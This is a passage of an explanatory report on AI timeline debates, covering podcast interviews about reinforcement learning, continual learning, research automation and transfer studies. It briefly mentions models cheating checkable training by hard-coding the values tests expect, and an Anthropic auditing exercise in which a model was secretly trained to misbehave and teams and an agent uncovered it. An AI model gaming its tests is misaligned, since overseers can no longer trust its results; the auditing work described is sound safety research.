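The product exceeds 1 only if the second number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. This comes to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise elevenfold or twelvefold to reach it. They think even 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate the help they get and because staff time is only one of the things research needs. But they also think the figure is rising as models improve, and they don't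 rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. If research effort had still only tripled, a tenfold gain would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster too, since companies now run so many coding models, and that would push the threshold back up. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself in September 2026, and it doesn't show how close it was.

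An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. AI could greatly improve the parts of model-building that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while other parts improve slowly. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think models could rapidly get better at mathematics and programming while improving more slowly at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

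Forecasters mostly expected no large acceleration soon. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029, while the superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a company could automate all of its research and still progress at roughly its old speed if it lacked chips or good ideas.

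The comparison between teams that Besiroglu wanted has become easier to run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents for the extra labour because human researchers are expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

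## Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on reinforcement learning as the route to AGI (May 2025)

Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI still lacked several major abilities. A month after they appeared, Patel interviewed two Anthropic researchers who believed developers already had the method for adding those abilities. Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling up reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken, who studied how models work internally, had both been on the show a year earlier. In Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Douglas said the biggest change since then was that reinforcement learning on language models "has finally worked". He said there was "proof of an algorithm that can give us expert human reliability and performance", as long as the model gets the right feedback.

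Douglas said that reinforcement learning had been conclusively shown to work only in competitive programming and mathematics. Models could solve very hard problems in those fields, but nobody had yet shown them working well for long periods. In 2024 he had blamed unreliability, since an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. He now thought the main obstacle was a lack of feedback. Models did well with a good feedback loop and struggled when a task was vague or required a lot of exploring. Bricken still thought unreliability was the better explanation.

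### How a checkable task trains a model

Before 2024, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves it towards the ones they prefer. Douglas said this doesn't necessarily make a model better at hard problems, because people are poor judges and tend to favour longer answers. A program that passes its tests is a much cleaner signal. Here is an invented example of how such training works:

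1. The developers write a task and some tests. The task is to write a function that finds the second-largest distinct number in a list. It should return 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, return 4 for 5, 5, 4, and report that there is no answer for 7, 7.
2. The model writes eight programs. They differ because it chooses each word partly at random.
3. A computer runs all eight. Two pass every test and score 1. The other six score 0, mostly because they mishandle repeated numbers.
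4. The training process compares each score with the average, 0.25. The passing programs are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The process adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the first two and less likely to write programs like the rest.
5. The process repeats this with thousands of other tasks.

No one has to read the programs, but Douglas warned that models sometimes cheat by finding out which values the tests expect and writing them into the program.

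If all eight programs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that passes a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while one that passes once in 10,000 tries has less than a 0.1% chance. Pretraining doesn't have this problem because, as Bricken explained, the model gets a signal at every word, even when it gave the right word only a 1% chance. Douglas said older game-playing systems barely improved for a long time at the start of training. Language models skip this stage because pretraining has already taught them to solve some easy tasks.

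### Why they expected it to extend

One reason was that companies had spent very little on reinforcement learning. Patel recalled Amodei writing that companies spent about $1 million on it, compared with hundreds of millions on the pretrained model. Douglas said companies wanted to get the method right before paying for a big run. He compared this to a space mission that may arrive sooner if it waits for a faster ship. He said OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power for o3 as for o1.

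On those figures, spending on reinforcement learning could grow a few hundredfold before it matched pretraining, an increase equal to between two and three more steps like the one from o1 to o3. After that it could grow only about as fast as companies' total computing power. This is a good reason to expect fast progress for a year or two, but it is little evidence about the 2030s.

Patel asked whether the training added any new ability. He cited a Tsinghua University study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when they had one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when they had many attempts and needed only one to be correct. The researchers concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning that training made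 more common.

Douglas replied that the training in that study had probably used far less computing power than pretraining. He also pointed out that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had gone beyond human knowledge through reinforcement learning alone. That is weak evidence for office work, because two-player games of this kind are, as he later said, "incredibly friendly" to the method. Bricken answered that an agent has so many possible actions that making the sensible ones likely is a large part of the job. A model that finds the right answer once in 200 tries isn't much use to somebody who can't tell which answer is right.

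Patel then asked them about Besiroglu's comparison of language models with AlphaZero. Douglas said the two differ in how they get their first reward. AlphaZero could start from nothing because one side wins every game, so it always received a signal. But it had no way to earn a first reward on real-world tasks, which require an understanding of language and the world. Language models have that understanding, so they can succeed occasionally and improve from there. This is a better answer than Patel had given Besiroglu because it explains why knowledge from text should help with training, though it doesn't show how far the improvement will go.

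Their other reason was that developers could build tasks and checks for new fields. Patel asked for public evidence that training on mathematics and code carried over to other domains. Douglas cited an OpenAI study in which doctors wrote marking criteria for answers to medical questions. Models answered the questions well and could apply the criteria. This shows that developers can build a grader for medicine, but it doesn't show that skill at mathematics carries over to medicine. Douglas suggested that if an ordinary person could apply the criteria, a model probably could too. He thought tasks that need taste would be harder, so AI was more likely to do Nobel-worthy science than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel.

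His example of transfer came from Anthropic. One team had secretly trained a model to misbehave in dozens of ways, all stemming from its belief that AI models do such things. Other teams had three days to work out what was wrong, and one succeeded in 90 minutes. Bricken later built an agent from Claude that could also solve the puzzle by testing its own hypotheses. Douglas said nobody had used reinforcement learning to train Claude for this. He expected such transfer to become obvious with more training, as it had between GPT-2, which developers fine-tuned for single tasks, and GPT-4, which did well on a wide range of them. The agent is encouraging evidence of transfer, though much of its work was coding, which Anthropic had trained heavily.

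### Learning on the job

Patel asked whether developers would have to build a separate training environment for every skill, which could mean "a decade of grinding". He said that people learn a job by doing it, and that a model that did the same could combine what all its copies learned in different jobs.

Bricken replied that people also need a lot of teaching, and that someone who had never used Photoshop would want to watch a demonstration. He added that models were probably still much smaller than the brain. The largest had about 2 trillion parameters, and the brain has 30 to 300 trillion synapses. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so he expected some of the gap in learning between models and people to close as models grew.

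Douglas conceded that there was no evidence that models learned as efficiently as people. He expected them to begin learning on the job within a year or two, and thought the difficulty was "more from a social dynamics aspect" than a technical one. Patel disagreed, saying that nobody was stopping him from using AI on his podcast, but the models forgot everything at the end of a session.

Douglas's examples suggest that Patel was right about this. He said models could store notes as text, but nobody knew whether that was enough or whether a model would have to update its parameters for each user. He also said ordinary feedback was easy to misread. A user's thumbs-up could be a terrible reward signal, and he sometimes rejected a suggestion from Claude that was 90% right and copied out the part he wanted. These are technical problems, and models' difficulty with learning on the job became the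 main reason for Patel's longer timelines.

### What they forecast

Patel likened computer use to language modelling in 2007, when researchers had already trained a model on two trillion words but ChatGPT was still many years and several discoveries away. Douglas saw nothing "fundamentally different about computer use" compared with software engineering, except that it was slightly harder to turn into a feedback loop. He said companies had put coding first because it was valuable and easier, and because their researchers respected a model that could beat them at mathematics more than one that could fill in a spreadsheet.

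Patel then asked for dates. The answers varied a lot in confidence:

| Task | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering without supervision | Between the end of 2025 and May 2026 | Douglas: "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer" |
| Three Photoshop effects in a row, or booking a flight | May 2026 | Douglas: "Totally" |
| Patel's taxes | May 2026 | Douglas: not "with a high degree of trust" |
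| Receipts for company expense reports | End of 2026 | Douglas: "Absolutely" |
| The whole of Patel's taxes, including searching his inbox and judging what was a business expense | End of 2026 | Douglas: "if someone cares about it" |
| Telling the user which items it is unsure about | End of 2026 | Douglas: yes, but "somewhat tricky" to do all the time |
| A "drop-in white collar worker" | Two to five years | Douglas: "very likely in two" and "almost overdetermined in five" |

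In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel reported them as saying that by the end of 2026 you would be able to tell an agent to do your taxes. This is firmer than what they told him, because Douglas's forecast for the full task depended on a company choosing to train for it, though he thought one person could solve it with a month of work. Patel objected during the interview that this was "not a real prediction". The condition makes the forecast hard to test, because if agents still couldn't do taxes at the end of 2026, Douglas could say nobody had tried.

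He said he would be "extremely surprised" if there weren't even weakly reliable computer-using agents by May 2026, and that such a failure would lengthen his timelines. He made an exception for the case where companies had put all their effort into software engineering.

Douglas also thought it "highly likely" that there would be too few chips to run all the useful AI workers in 2027 and 2028. Patel estimated that there would be 100 million high-end chips by 2028, each able to run about one human-level AI. Douglas countered that a chip could produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while people may think at about 10, so each chip might equal 100 people. That would make 10 billion workers, which seems inconsistent with his remark that AI would not double the world's population in 2028. His comparison counts only output speed, and a capable agent may need far more tokens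 than a person for the same work.

### Patel's objections and his date of 2028

Patel gave three reasons in the essay for betting against the tax forecast. The first was that feedback on long tasks comes slowly, since an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could check whether it had succeeded. Processing images of a screen also means that each attempt takes more computing power. If only 1% of attempts succeeded, a model would need about 200 hours of computer use for each success. During the interview, Bricken had said that models could practise the hard parts of a task separately, and Douglas had said that companies could run many attempts at once. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the computing power needed, while practising parts separately reduces both if somebody can check each part.

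His second objection was that developers lacked a large collection of recordings of people using computers. He quoted Mechanize, which compared this to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. Patel accepted that models might have learned a good deal about software from text, or might be able to build millions of their own practice interfaces, but he had seen no public evidence that they now needed less data.

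Finally, he argued that ideas that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get right. Training a model on mathematics and code with checkable answers sounds straightforward, but getting from GPT-4 to o1 took about two years. This is the weakest of the three objections if Douglas was right that computer use needs the same method with different tasks, because companies had already spent those two years developing that method.

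Patel himself thought there was an even chance that AI could do the tax task by 2028. It would have to do the job as well as a competent manager could in a week, including tracking down receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling in the form and sending it to the tax authority. He compared the agents of 2025 to GPT-2 and a tax-preparing agent to GPT-4, which came out four years after GPT-2. Computer use had less data to learn from than language did, but more researchers and computing power, and he thought these differences might cancel out. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 that would be of little practical use.

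### Do skills spread beyond checkable tasks?

Later research supports the claim that models can learn a task when there is a good way to check their answers, but gives less support to the idea that the resulting skills carry over to other tasks by themselves. The skills do seem to carry over between checkable tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one kind of automatically scored puzzle and tested them on others. Training on algorithm puzzles improved results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry.

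Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found a limit to this. They compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by about 3 points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by about 3 points elsewhere. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems of a different kind. Training on mathematics improved results in code, and training on code improved results in mathematics, but neither improved results in law, finance or medicine, even though a computer could mark the questions in those fields.

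Tasks without a correct answer are a different problem. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that models trained to reason through mathematics did worse than ordinary chat models on everyday requests. They then trained models to reason before answering such requests, scoring the answers with a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. These models scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than models given the usual training from human feedback.

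In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained the same model several times, always with 5,000 prompts and the same training procedure, and changed only the type of prompt and the scoring method.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
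| Mathematics problems, with a check on the answer | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at chat, but training on chat requests with a reward model helped about twice as much on one of the two chat benchmarks. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored about the same on chat as the one trained on mathematics. Surprisingly, training on chat requests improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model had no access to correct answers.

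Yin and colleagues also tested the trained models with up to 32 attempts at each competition problem. Unlike those in the Tsinghua study, the trained models stayed ahead of the original model at every number of attempts. However, 32 attempts may be too few for the original to catch up.

The most useful of these results for Douglas's forecast is that a learned judge can replace a strict check. But he had called people's preferences an unreliable signal, and another AI model did the judging in both chat benchmarks. A second judge gave much lower scores, though it ranked the models in the same order. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead turned open-ended requests into multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark. This method beat training from human feedback by about 3 points on average.

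All of these studies used small models, and Yin and colleagues tested only single replies, not long tasks on a computer. The studies can't rule out Douglas's view that skills will spread once companies use far more computing power, and outsiders have no good way to check it. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, still had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that he held the same hypothesis about scale as in 2017.

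The data company Scale AI helps Google DeepMind and Meta train models. That month its product head, Chetan Rane, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of its training work now involved reinforcement learning, up from probably under a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use banking websites, its trainers build simulated sites that cover almost every step a customer might take. Rane said there was proof of "some amount of generalization" but that there were "fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells training data, so it has an interest in saying this, but its account fits the research. It also partly answers Patel's objection about data, since companies can create the data they lack, though they may have to do it one task at a time.

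## The host's turn to longer timelines over learning on the job (June to December 2025)

On 2 June 2025, soon after interviewing Douglas and Bricken, Patel wrote in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay that trying to get useful work out of language models "has extended my timelines". It is hard to tell by how much, because he had rarely put dates on his own expectations. In *Will scaling work?*, from December 2023, he wrote a debate between a Believer, who trusted that bigger models would keep getting more capable, and a Skeptic, who thought they were running out of data and had mostly memorised their answers. He gave the Skeptic a 30% chance of being right. By April 2025 he was less settled, and he changed his mind about the intelligence explosion several times while preparing for the *AI 2027* interview.

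| Date | Event | Patel's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AGI, reached through bigger models, better algorithms and better hardware | 70% by 2040 |
| June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 50% by 2032 |
| December 2025 | The same ability | 5 to 10 years after a first version, which he expected in 2026 |
| December 2025 | AGI, meaning AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | "in the next decade or two" |

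The first two rows don't show Patel moving to later dates. Spreading his 70% evenly over the years to 2040 would put his 2023 median in 2036, four years after the date he gave in June 2025. The two forecasts are for different events, but he wrote that AI able to learn on the job would bring at least an intelligence explosion. So he must have extended a shorter timeline that he held in between and never published. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a thread in which Patel called his timelines only slightly longer than those of many of his guests. The change was clearer in December 2025, when Patel predicted that models would make real progress on this kind of learning by 2030 and that AGI would turn out to need other things as well.

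### What he could not teach the models

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast, to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose, pick clips to post online and help him write essays. These are short, text-only tasks, so models should be good at them. He scored the models 5 out of 10, and rewording the instructions didn't improve them much. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked.

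**Continual learning** means learning from experience on the job and retaining what was learned. Standard language models can't do this because developers fix their parameters before release, after which users can change only the text the models read. Patel drew a comparison with learning the saxophone. A child normally blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. In his analogy, each student gets only one attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thought this would fail however good the notes were.

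Models do learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model. Its suggestions for the next paragraph were good, but it lost everything it had picked up about his taste when the session ended. Some products, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, extend a session by summarising its history and continuing from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code would then undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work less well outside software, where workers put less of what they know into words.

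Developers can also retrain a model for a particular task, but somebody has to build practice problems and a way to score them. Patel could imagine a smarter model doing this for itself after some general feedback, but he thought it sounded very hard.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Bricken had told him that even then, companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar tasks within five years. Patel agreed that AI would do many of the tasks, but he thought an assistant that never got to know the firm could not replace an employee. His experience is useful evidence about editing a podcast with the models of mid-2025, but weaker evidence about the average office job. Mowshowitz quotes Matt Reardon, who accused Patel of assuming that the work closest to him was unusually hard to automate.

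The test for the host's 2032 bet is whether an AI video editor, after six months on the job, would understand his preferences and his channel as well as a human hired on the same day. He had no method in mind for achieving this when he chose the date. But the first GPT model had come out only about seven years before he made the bet, so he thought another seven years might be enough for somebody to find a method.

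He also expected the chance of AGI in any one year to fall sharply after 2030. Developers had been increasing the computing power in their largest training runs more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, electricity and money would all stop this growth. A forecaster who believes this should put a lot of probability on the next few years and a lot on the 2040s, a spread that an even-odds date of 2032 doesn't show.

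### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel was "especially bullish" about the decades after that. He argued that people can't copy a skill into someone else's head, but an AI company could run copies of one model as accountants, editors and engineers, and merge what they learned back into the model. The model would end up knowing how to do every job, and might in effect be superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. Unlike Kokotajlo's intelligence explosion, this one would come from AI working across the economy and would not depend on AI doing AI research.

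Ryan Greenblatt, whose GPT-4o programs had done well on Chollet's puzzles, replied that it might be slow if each lesson took a lot of computing power. Patel himself qualified the idea in December. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their clients, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing the others had missed. He also expected the first version of the ability to be poor and rivals to copy it quickly, so no company would gain a large lead.

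### Replies to the June essay

Kokotajlo agreed with most of the essay. He predicted that learning on the job would arrive at the end of 2028 because he expected the superhuman coder early that year. Research would then speed up so much that advances that felt like they belonged in 2032 would come before the year ended. In *AI 2027*, the first version of learning on the job is a crude one in which the company adds a round of training on recent work every week, then every day. A better method replaces it some months later.

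Kokotajlo did not show any arithmetic, but the scenario's multiplier produces his date. Early 2028 to mid-2032 is nearly four and a half years, and at five times the usual speed, that much work takes about 11 months. The two men could therefore agree on how hard the problem was and differ only about the multiplier. Kokotajlo's date is only as strong as the case for the fivefold speedup, and learning over months of work may be slower to test than most changes to a model.

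Greenblatt had about the same median as Patel, roughly 2032 for the point at which things would "go crazy", but disagreed about the cause. He thought people learn on the job mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models can't reliably tell when they have done well, especially once training rewards them for believing so, and they learn less from each example than people do. He called both gaps quantitative and said they were shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought ordinary retraining with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy product.

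Greenblatt gave a reason to think this difference, though one of degree, would take a long time to close. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. A model that learned as much from each operation as a person does would be vastly superhuman after such a run. He expected developers to make up for models' poor learning with more data and practice tasks, and to automate AI research before any model matched the best human learners.

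Mowshowitz said he would bet on both of Patel's milestones coming sooner than Patel's dates, 2028 for the taxes and 2032 for learning on the job. Patel could have collected examples of his own edits and given them to the model at the start of every session, and a programmer could write the reason for an optimisation into the code, where the model would see it. The saxophone comparison also understates what a user can do. A model can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes and use tools, and the teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as he likes. Mowshowitz also pointed out how much employers and schools invest in people. Doctors train for about a decade, and nobody had put comparable effort into one AI employee.

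He had not built any of this and admitted that it would take a team. But the point about effort is a good one, since a hundred hours is about two and a half weeks of a new employee's time. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a different reason for caution about 2032. He thought such limits tend to hold until someone finds a trick, as happened with training models to reason, and that forecasters can't predict such tricks. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models lack continual learning but denies that this matters to the current path of progress. He already counted existing models as AGI and expected continual learning to produce a new type of AI later.

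### Ilya Sutskever on why people learn better

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever supported Patel's view. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then started Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and has no product. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considered their most basic fault.

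Sutskever had started from the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and, when told about it, bring back the first. He suspected that researchers choose training tasks with the tests in mind. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models were like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem and then generate extra ones.

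Part of the human advantage may be a value function, an estimate made partway through a task of how well it is going. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, without a teacher scoring every turn, because they can feel how badly they are doing. This is close to Greenblatt's point about self-checking. Sutskever thought that human emotions might serve partly as a value function, and recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions to a brain injury. The man could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. But Sutskever also said that a value function only saves time, and that anything it makes possible can be done more slowly without one.

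Sutskever's main argument was about evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of it could explain why people see and move so well, as Erdil had also argued. It can't explain why they learn mathematics and programming so reliably, because those skills are too new. People must therefore have a better general way of learning, and if brains have one, machines presumably can too. The inference from the newness of these skills to a better way of learning seems sound, but it doesn't show when machines will have it. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI's future* (2025) reproduces a summary according to which he forecast AI that learns like this, at a superhuman level, in 5 to 20 years. He told Patel that he had ideas about the method but could not discuss them.

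He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the age of research had returned. He doubted that a hundred times more computing power would transform everything. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later said scaling would keep improving models, but that something important would still be missing.

Besiroglu had stressed that important ideas came from companies with many chips, but Sutskever said that AlexNet had needed two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper had used more than 64. Patel answered that people built on the transformer only after it had proved itself at larger and larger scale, and Sutskever agreed. It may therefore take few chips to find an idea but many to learn which of fifty ideas is right. Sutskever also has an interest in this question because, by public estimates Patel cited, OpenAI spends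 more on experiments in a year than his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised in total.

They agreed on what the goal should be. Sutskever said the term AGI had misled people, because "a human being is not an AGI". People, he said, know little and learn what they need. He imagined releasing something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old and sending it to become a programmer or a doctor. When Patel described copies that merged what they learned, Sutskever thought that very rapid economic growth was possible, but that nobody could say how rapid, because the world is large and parts of it move slowly.

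### If models will soon learn on the job, why teach them Excel?

A week after that interview, Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that short timelines were incompatible with the way AI companies were training their models. The companies were paying for simulated environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He wrote that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not near if they won't.

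Patel expected two answers. One was that the clumsy training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn properly. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that a company aiming only at AI research would have no reason to train models to make slides.

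The other answer was that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy learn it at work. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but he thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He gave the example of a biologist who had to judge whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel replied that the model would need new training for the way each laboratory prepares its slides, then for the next small task, and that nobody would pay for it all.

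The first half of the dilemma is too strong. Companies sell a new model every few months, so skills they build in today can earn back their cost well before a better method arrives, even if that method is only two or three years away. A company unsure of the date would build in skills and work on the better method at the same time. The spending is evidence that its managers don't count on human-like learning within months, a much weaker conclusion than Patel's. One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast similarly objected that OpenAI's reported hiring of Wall Street staff to produce training data might show only that it wanted a product for rich customers.

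Another reader questioned the second half of the dilemma, suggesting that practice in enough different environments might itself teach a model how to learn. The training that Patel called pointless could then produce the ability he wanted. Amodei gave much the same answer in February 2026, when Patel put the dilemma to him as a paraphrase of Richard Sutton's objection to language models. Amodei said that Anthropic does not build environments to cover every skill. He said the first GPT model was trained on a narrow set of texts, mostly fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expected reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as companies moved from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

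The studies of transfer don't settle this. Hu and colleagues saw no transfer to law or medicine, but they trained on one subject at a time, and Amodei's claim is about breadth. The reader proposed the right experiment, testing whether models trained in more environments pick up an unfamiliar task faster, with no further training. Only the large companies could run it at full scale.

The computing power required may matter too. Patel quoted an estimate by Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to bring a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next. If each tenfold increase brings an equal gain, the few hundredfold that companies could add before spending as much on it as on pretraining would be worth about 40% of a generation. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees steady gains from each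 tenfold increase across many tasks. This is compatible with Ord's estimate, because those gains could be steady but small.

Amodei's second answer was that models already learn well from the material in a context of a million tokens. At Douglas's guess of 10 tokens a second for human thought, a million tokens is 28 hours, or three and a half working days, and the six months in Patel's bet would be about 36 million. Much of what an employee thinks isn't worth keeping, so a good summary might make up much of the difference. In Patel's experience with Claude Code, though, summaries left out things that should have been kept.

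### Continual learning in 2026

Opinion swung back towards short timelines early in 2026. After a year of growing scepticism, many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours. Patel did not change his argument, and in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz calls Patel "remarkably obsessed with continual learning".

In August 2026, Patel (2026) returned to the saxophone example in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He imagined an endless queue of beginners, each adding to the notes for the next, and still thought that none of them would play well on the first try. He wrote that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people while it depends on files of notes from one session to the next, but he gave no new date. In December 2025 he had thought that companies would probably release something in 2026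 that they called continual learning, but he still wrote that real continual learning was yet to come.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Greenblatt had said that coding agents fell short of what a person does in three hours because they were poor agents, and that lasting memory was not the main problem. He seems to have been right about software, where agents have since taken on far longer tasks while still relying on notes. Memory within a task clearly matters, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning. But those games are short, and models struggled to learn from experience in Epoch AI's longer board game. The *'continual learning' directory* on Gwern Branwen's site also lists a 2026 benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues that measures how coding agents degrade over long, repeated work.

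If companies solve continual learning, they will face other problems. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a researcher's conference talk, points out that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume the model stays the same. Patel made the same point about regulation. He argued that a check before release means little if the model changes every day, and suggested monthly or quarterly inspections.

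He had also changed his mind about competition. In December he expected that no company would get far ahead. By August he thought that the company with the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and extend its lead. Customers would find it hard to leave, because switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a novice. He didn't explain how this fit with the diminishing returns he had described eight months earlier. The two forecasts are consistent only if those returns set in late.

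The August essay also calculates that giving everyone an AI colleague could be expensive. Chips run a large model efficiently only when they produce text for thousands of requests at once, over 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3, by Patel's rough estimate. If learning how a customer works means changing all of the model's parameters, that customer needs a separate copy, and one person using it alone might pay more than a hundred times as much for the same work. A large firm could send enough requests to run its copy efficiently, but a podcast with a few editors would need developers to find a way to store what the model had learned in a small add-on to the shared version.

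## Richard Sutton on language models as a dead end (September 2025)

By the summer of 2025 Patel thought that AI could not replace employees until it learned on the job, but he left open whether developers could add that ability to language models. In September he put the question to Richard Sutton, who thought developers should start from something else. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Andrew Barto. The words "dead end" come from Patel's full title for the interview. In the transcript, Sutton says that language models start "in the wrong place". He gave no date for AGI but said researchers would eventually work out how intelligence works.

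### The bitter lesson

Many people who build language models admire Sutton for *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019. In it, he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge. Human knowledge helps at first, he said, and researchers enjoy putting it in, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually wins.

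Chess researchers spent years on programs that drew on human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. Statistical speech recognisers outperformed those with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks outperformed vision programs that looked for edges.

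Language models improve with computing power and contain few hand-written rules about language, so many readers took the essay as support for them. Sutton told Patel that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected them to run out of text and lose to systems that learn from experience, making them another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* later restated the case in terms of computing power. It argued that most of the computing power used for an LLM goes to running it after release, when it learns nothing, and that before release it trains on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience.

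The 2019 essay supports both readings. Sutton wrote that he wanted AI that can discover as people do, not AI that contains what people have discovered, and a model trained on the internet sounds like the latter. But in his examples, the knowledge that failed was what researchers had designed into their programs. He counted speech recognisers that learned from "huge training sets" among the winners, and those sets were recordings of people talking. His case against language models therefore extends the lesson to data that people produce, which the essay's examples hardly test. He was less definite in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, where he said "We just have to see" whether something else will replace LLMs, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

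### Goals and ground truth

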